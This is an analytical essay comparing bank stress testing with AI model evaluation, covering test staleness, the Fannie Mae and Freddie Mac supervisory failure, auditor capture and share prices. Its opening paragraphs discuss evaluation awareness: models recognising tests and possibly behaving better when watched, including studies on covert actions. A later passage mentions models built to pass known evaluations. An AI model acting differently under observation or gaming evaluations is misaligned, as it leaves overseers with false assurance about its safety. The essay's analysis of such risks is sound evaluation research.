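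An AI model might recognize that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, makes the test unlike real use in a way that more trials can't fix. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026, with co-authors from AISI) measured how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Roughly speaking, a model with a score of 0.89, given one record of each kind, would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time. The newest model in each closed-source family did best.

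Suppose a model fails on 5% of the requests it classifies as real and on none that it recognises as tests. If it classified all 300 trials in a test as real, the chance of seeing no failures would be about one in five million. If it recognised 270 of them as tests, only the other 30 could produce a failure, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. A tester who saw no failures in 300 trials would still report a failure rate below 1%.

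That example assumes the model acts on what it recognises, which Li and colleagues did not measure. The evidence on whether models do so is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that one group found that changing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions, while another found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. A tester therefore can't assume that every clean result occurs only because the model recognised the test, but can't rule that out from the score alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and advises readers to weigh its results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

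### How long does a result last?

The Federal Reserve published its annual stress test results on June 24, 2026, using banks' positions at the end of 2025. That delay is tolerable because a bank in June still holds most of the mortgages it had in December.

Two days later, Forkast reports, the US government cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for public release, and it went live on July 9. Eight weeks after that, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as its top model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic had published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, and followed them with the 5.1 versions later in the year. An annual test in June could have included Anthropic's June models but would have missed GPT-5.6. By the next test, GPT-5.6 would have been out of date for nine months.

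An annual test could miss a large change in capabilities. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI has estimated, it grows almost sixfold in a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). If the sector's best model could handle two-hour tasks at one test, the best model at the next could handle tasks of nearly 12 hours.

Developers don't wait a year and usually test a model before releasing it, but this leaves less time for testing. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days rather than weeks, often with limits on how many queries they can send.

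A test result can also become outdated when the model stays the same. A developer may later connect the model to email or a payment system, or outsiders may write better software around it, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo. Lower token prices can also make a result outdated. AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. If the price per token fell to a twentieth of its current level, an attacker could buy the larger budget for what the smaller one costs today.

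Mehta adapts the bank template to AI's capability cycles, which are much shorter than credit cycles. Safety buffers would depend on recent data, from a window set according to how quickly AI capabilities double. If an evaluation showed that a model had crossed a danger threshold announced in advance, controls would tighten at once, even if the data in the window did not yet reflect the change. The coordinator would also recalculate a model's risk score whenever the model's reach changed, including when it gained access to a payment system.

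These changes are sensible and much better than an annual test, but a fast trigger still depends on a good measurement. If the threshold were an eight-hour horizon, a test using 2.5 million tokens would put the best models at two hours and leave the controls unchanged, while one using 50 million would put the same models at 14 hours and trigger tighter controls. Testing more often with the smaller budget would repeat the underestimate.

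### Bank scenarios are invented too

A defender of the bank template can reply that this holds AI to a standard banks don't meet. Nobody knows whether the next recession will bring 10% unemployment. Mehta points out that risk-weighted assets are also estimates, and that supervisors have still found them useful.

Bank models are sometimes wrong. When the Federal Reserve Board froze the banks' buffers in February, Vice Chair Michelle Bowman said the delay would let it correct "any deficiencies in our supervisory models" (Reg Report, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026). Morgan Stanley had challenged its preliminary buffer in 2025, and the Board agreed to recalculate it. The Federal Reserve then reduced the assumed share lost in one model to the 50% mentioned above, in line with that decision. Past data can also mislead. The Federal Reserve had to adjust its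 model of fraud and computer failures because the pandemic had distorted the economic figures behind it.

The reply answers the objection that a test needs a true scenario or a perfect model, but bank supervisors and AI evaluators still differ in how they can find and limit errors. If the default rate in the first example turns out to be 9% instead of 6%, the bank loses $4.5bn instead of $3bn, and it can't lose more than the $100bn it lent. Borrowers default every year, so the supervisor can compare the model with what happened and correct it. In one AI test, changing a single setting changed the estimated horizon by a factor of seven, and even the better figure measures ability rather than harm.

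For common AI failures, such as wrong orders or leaked customer records, much of this difference could disappear. Companies could record what each incident cost, and a supervisor could eventually project such losses much as the Federal Reserve projects losses from fraud. For catastrophes, most of the difference remains, because the data needed to remove it would have to come from actual catastrophes. A supervisor can still act on a test that reveals a dangerous ability, because the result is a lower bound on what the AI can do, and further testing can only raise it. A test that finds no dangerous ability deserves much less weight than a bank's pass, which allows the bank to pay dividends.

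## Could stress tests of a few AI firms give false assurance?

When a bank passes a stress test, the result can also create false assurance by making people more confident than the test justifies. The costliest American example came before the 2009 tests and involved only two firms, so in number of firms it is closer to frontier AI than today's test of 32 banks is.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

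Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them. In mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2tn of American home loans. A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise them and made it base a capital requirement on a stress test. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, economists at regional Federal Reserve banks, explains why the test failed.

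OFHEO, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, spent almost a decade building their stress test, which took effect in 2002. Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded, in a paper in the Fannie Mae Papers series, that a firm meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. For 24 quarters both firms reported more capital than the test required. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control. By 2018 they had drawn $191.5bn from the Treasury, according to FHFA's *Quarterly Draws on Treasury Commitments to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2023).

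OFHEO fitted its model to mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, newer data showed they were 16 times as likely. The old model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default over two years, but 2% to 2.5% did.

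Frame and colleagues reran the credit part of the test with better models, keeping OFHEO's scenario. The law required at least $0.45 of capital for every $100 of guaranteed mortgages. These are the losses each model would have projected when the government stepped in:

| Model | Projected loss per $100 of mortgages |
|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | $0.51 |
| The same model, refitted every quarter | $1.70 |
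| Refitted, with credit scores, loan paperwork and local economic data added | $3.70 |

The scenario was also too mild. It assumed that house prices would fall 11% from their peak, but they fell almost 18%. (Barnard's case study gives the assumed fall as 13%, but the figure in the original study is 11%.) OFHEO's scenario had prices rising for the first ten quarters, when new loans are increasingly likely to default. With the real path of prices and the best of the three models, the test would have shown a shortfall in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the rescue.

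Frame and colleagues criticise the early price rise but don't think the test was bad just because its scenario was mild. A scenario harsh enough to guarantee that the firms never failed might cost more than it was worth. They are more troubled that the test counted only loans the firms already had. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have included them. An evaluation of an AI developer's current model has a similar gap, because it leaves out the model the developer will train next.

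### The record since then

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. Under the rules for growing banks, it would not have faced the supervisory stress test until 2024, so its failure shows a gap in coverage more than a mistaken pass. The bank had grown quickly and put depositors' money into bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. In its April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve blamed both the bank's managers and its own supervisors.

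Some banks wrongly passed the European Union's early stress tests. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. Barnard notes that a regulatory agency ran those tests and that results improved after the European Central Bank took over in 2014. However, he doubts anyone can show that the change of tester caused the improvement.

David Aikman, who used to work on financial stability at the Bank of England, argues more broadly in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) that stress tests have become predictable and reassuring. The Bank of England's 2021 test assumed that world growth fell by about seven standard deviations, yet no major UK bank dropped below its pass mark. But a measure based on share prices suggested that the same banks would be £50bn to £60bn short of capital in a severe market fall.

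Aikman blames optimistic assumptions, such as funding markets that keep working in a crisis, and the position of supervisors, who would reveal that they had let weakness build up if they reported that it was widespread. The International Monetary Fund, which doesn't supervise the banks, ran its own test in October 2020, and about 30% of the most systemically important banks fell below a CET1 ratio of 8%. That comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests covered different banks under different scenarios. Banks may also be safer than they were, an explanation Aikman considers and rejects. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the 2026 American test produced the smallest fall in combined capital since a reform in 2020, which is consistent with either lenient tests or safer banks.

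The best evidence in favour of stress tests comes from 2009. Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino found that investors had mostly guessed which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. When supervisors published the figures, banks with larger shortfalls than expected lost value, so investors had learned something from the test. Their reaction doesn't prove that the figures were right, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that such tests are only for show.

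### What changes when there are few firms?

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. For projecting losses, the number of firms matters less than the number of loans. OFHEO supervised only two firms, but Frame and colleagues were able to build a much better model than OFHEO's because they drew on a database covering about 40 million mortgages. The AI counterpart of a loan is probably an incident or a test attempt, and a single developer can supply thousands of attempts. Adding more developers would not quickly fill the gap in the record of serious harm.

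A small number of firms is also easier to supervise. A supervisor could keep a permanent team at each of ten developers, which would be impractical for thousands of banks. It would still have to notice a newcomer growing as fast as Silicon Valley Bank did. Ball and Ramakrishnan's count also leaves out foreign developers.

Testing only a few firms does make their results harder to compare. In the 2026 bank test, First Citizens' low point stood out against 31 other results. If one of six AI developers scores badly, the tester has only five other results to help judge whether that developer is careless or the test happens to suit its rivals' models.

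I think the political problem is worse.

The two firms OFHEO regulated spent $172.4m on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, while OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, its 2005 budget required that its director be replaced before the money was released. Frame and colleagues also point out that if OFHEO had enforced a stricter test, the two firms might have had to shrink or charge more, which would have made mortgages scarcer for borrowers in a falling market.

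An AI supervisor could face the same pressure if a failed test meant withdrawing a model that hospitals, banks and government departments use every day. Large banks do sometimes fail stress tests, however. Citigroup failed the Federal Reserve's test in 2014, and Barnard reports that the bank's market value dropped 6%. The Federal Reserve was able to fail such a large bank partly because Congress doesn't set its budget.

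Mehta proposes protections against capture, including a waiting period before officials can join AI labs, disclosure of private meetings, and enough in-house expertise to check what the labs report. Mehta also warns that a government could use the supervisor to punish a lab that had fallen out of political favour. With so few labs, it would be easy to single one out.

### Who runs the test, and who pays for it?

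Barnard finds only minor gaming of bank stress tests. In one study he cites, covering the years to 2013, tested banks cut dividends and share buybacks in the quarter before the test and paid out more than other banks the rest of the year. Another found that large banks were, if anything, more likely to fail than their results on the Federal Reserve's models suggested. Barnard cautions that neither study firmly establishes cause and effect.

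Mehta, by contrast, says banks game their risk weights by choosing favourable assumptions for their own models. Mehta offers no figures, but cites the international rules that regulators wrote in response. Under those rules, the risk-weighted assets a bank reports from its own models can't be less than 72.5% of the standard calculation. (Mehta calls this a cap, but it is a floor.) Suppose the standard method gives $1,000bn and the bank's model gives $600bn. The bank must use $725bn, so an 8% capital requirement comes to $58bn instead of $48bn.

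Both claims can be true, because the Federal Reserve runs the stress test models itself, while the bank builds the models behind those risk weights. AI developers run many of their own evaluations, so their position is closer to that of a bank building its own models. Mehta would therefore give evaluators standard tables for scoring a model's autonomy and reach, and have labs publish the standard score beside their own.

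Barnard's evidence also comes from years when the Federal Reserve kept its models secret. Banking groups sued in 2024, complaining that the secret models produced volatile and sometimes unfair results, and Hintze (2026) credits the lawsuit with prompting the later reforms. In October 2025, Federal Reserve staff asked the Board to publish the models for comment in a memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025). According to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese financial news report, the Board adopted the reforms in September 2026, largely as proposed. Barr cast the only vote against them and warned that they would significantly weaken the tests.

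OFHEO's experience gives some support to that warning. The law required OFHEO to describe its test in enough detail for anyone with the data to reproduce it. It therefore published every equation, and changing one became a cumbersome legal process. An earlier draft of the same study (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013), cited in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, says that publication also let the two firms take risks the model missed. The evidence that publication kept OFHEO from updating the model is stronger than the evidence that the firms exploited it, since their lending standards slipped only modestly in the data. The Federal Reserve has so far avoided that problem with updates. On the day it adopted the reforms, it also asked for comments on a better model of banks' fee and other non-interest income.

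Publishing the test itself is riskier for AI than for banks. A bank that knows the scenario can improve its result by holding fewer loans that would go bad in it, which makes the bank safer in at least that scenario. But if a model is built to pass a known evaluation, as Barnard fears, it may behave no better anywhere else. An evaluator could publish its methods and scoring rules but keep the questions secret, which would let outsiders criticise the test without making it useless.

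Secrecy doesn't help if the evaluator depends on the company it evaluates. Before 2008, for example, credit rating agencies were paid by the issuers whose securities they rated. A few large banks created most of the complex mortgage securities, so an agency that gave a harsh rating risked losing a client it could not easily replace. The agencies also advised on the design of securities they then rated, which made a good rating almost certain.

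Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor paid equally by three of them would lose a third of that income if one left. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. If the audits cover only those controls, a clean report will mean that a company followed its procedures, which is useful to know but doesn't show that its models are safe.

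Some of these problems can be fixed. After the crisis, regulators stopped rating agencies from rating products they had helped design, and a similar rule could stop an auditor from assessing safeguards it had advised on. A public body could also choose the auditors and collect the fees, so that no company could dismiss an auditor for an unfavorable report.

### Can investors do some of the supervising?

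Anthropic's shares have traded since November 19, so Mehta's claim that nobody reprices an AI lab's risk can now be tested. The company was worth roughly $1.75tn at the first day's close, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Fortune reported that the shares fell below their offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by December 4.

But harm to outsiders would barely move that price. Suppose investors see a 1% chance that a model will cause $100bn of harm, and expect the company to pay 5% of the bill. The expected harm is $1bn, but the expected cost to shareholders is $50m, or about 0.003% of $1.75tn. Even if the company had to pay the whole bill, the expected cost would be only 0.06%, too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth, so the price doesn't reflect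 harm beyond that.

Bad loans hurt a bank's shareholders before its depositors, so a supervisor can use the bank's share price to help judge the risk to depositors. That is why Aikman could use share prices to question the Bank of England's result. No similar calculation would estimate how dangerous Anthropic's models are from its share price. A new model with alarming abilities might raise the price if customers wanted those abilities.

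The listing could still encourage caution by making a public failure expensive. A 6% fall, like Citigroup's, would take about $105bn off a company worth $1.75tn. But the risk of such a loss would also give the company a strong reason to press its auditor for a more lenient report.

### Does the function transfer without the form?

Mehta raises the false-assurance objection to the proposal's safety buffers. The metrics are estimates built on other estimates, AI may change too fast for supervisors to exercise judgment, and the agency Mehta has in mind currently shows little interest in enforcement. The scheme could therefore import "the appearance of rigour" from banking without the conditions that make the bank rules work.

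Mehta again replies that only the function of the bank rules has to transfer, and adds that pilot exercises should calibrate the metrics and may prove them wrong. This is a better answer than insisting that the metrics are already sound. Mehta would also review the reporting rules at least once a year, with a faster route for emergencies, which addresses OFHEO's worst mistake.

The proposed exercises would simulate events such as an insider stealing from a lab, and measure how quickly people identified the problem and responded. That could show whether the reporting system works. But the buffers depend on whether a model with a risk score of 40 is more dangerous than one with a score of 8, and the exercises would provide much less evidence about that. Until someone has checked the scores against outcomes, publishing them as ratios and tiers would encourage people to trust them more than they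 should.

Barnard makes a weaker claim for the analogy. He told Aaron, a podcast host, that it was "not terribly weak" but that he didn't want to overstate it. He said most of its value came from seeing how complex regulation works in practice. The false-assurance objection barely weakens that view, because the OFHEO case is as instructive as a success would have been.

Microsoft, whose project commissioned Judge's study, sees bank stress tests more as a source of insight than as a trigger for enforcement. That view is convenient for a company that sells AI, but some critics of bank tests want something similar. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, thinks supervisors should use the tests to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, and stop using them to set capital requirements. Aikman recommends reverse stress tests, which start from a disaster and work back to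 what could cause it. For AI, evaluators might start with a nationwide hospital shutdown and work out which model abilities, tools and failed safeguards would be enough to cause it.

An exercise like that has no pass mark, so no developer could advertise a pass. It also doesn't require anyone to act on its findings. A supervisor could deal with this by tightening controls if there is evidence of a dangerous ability, but not relaxing any after a clean result.
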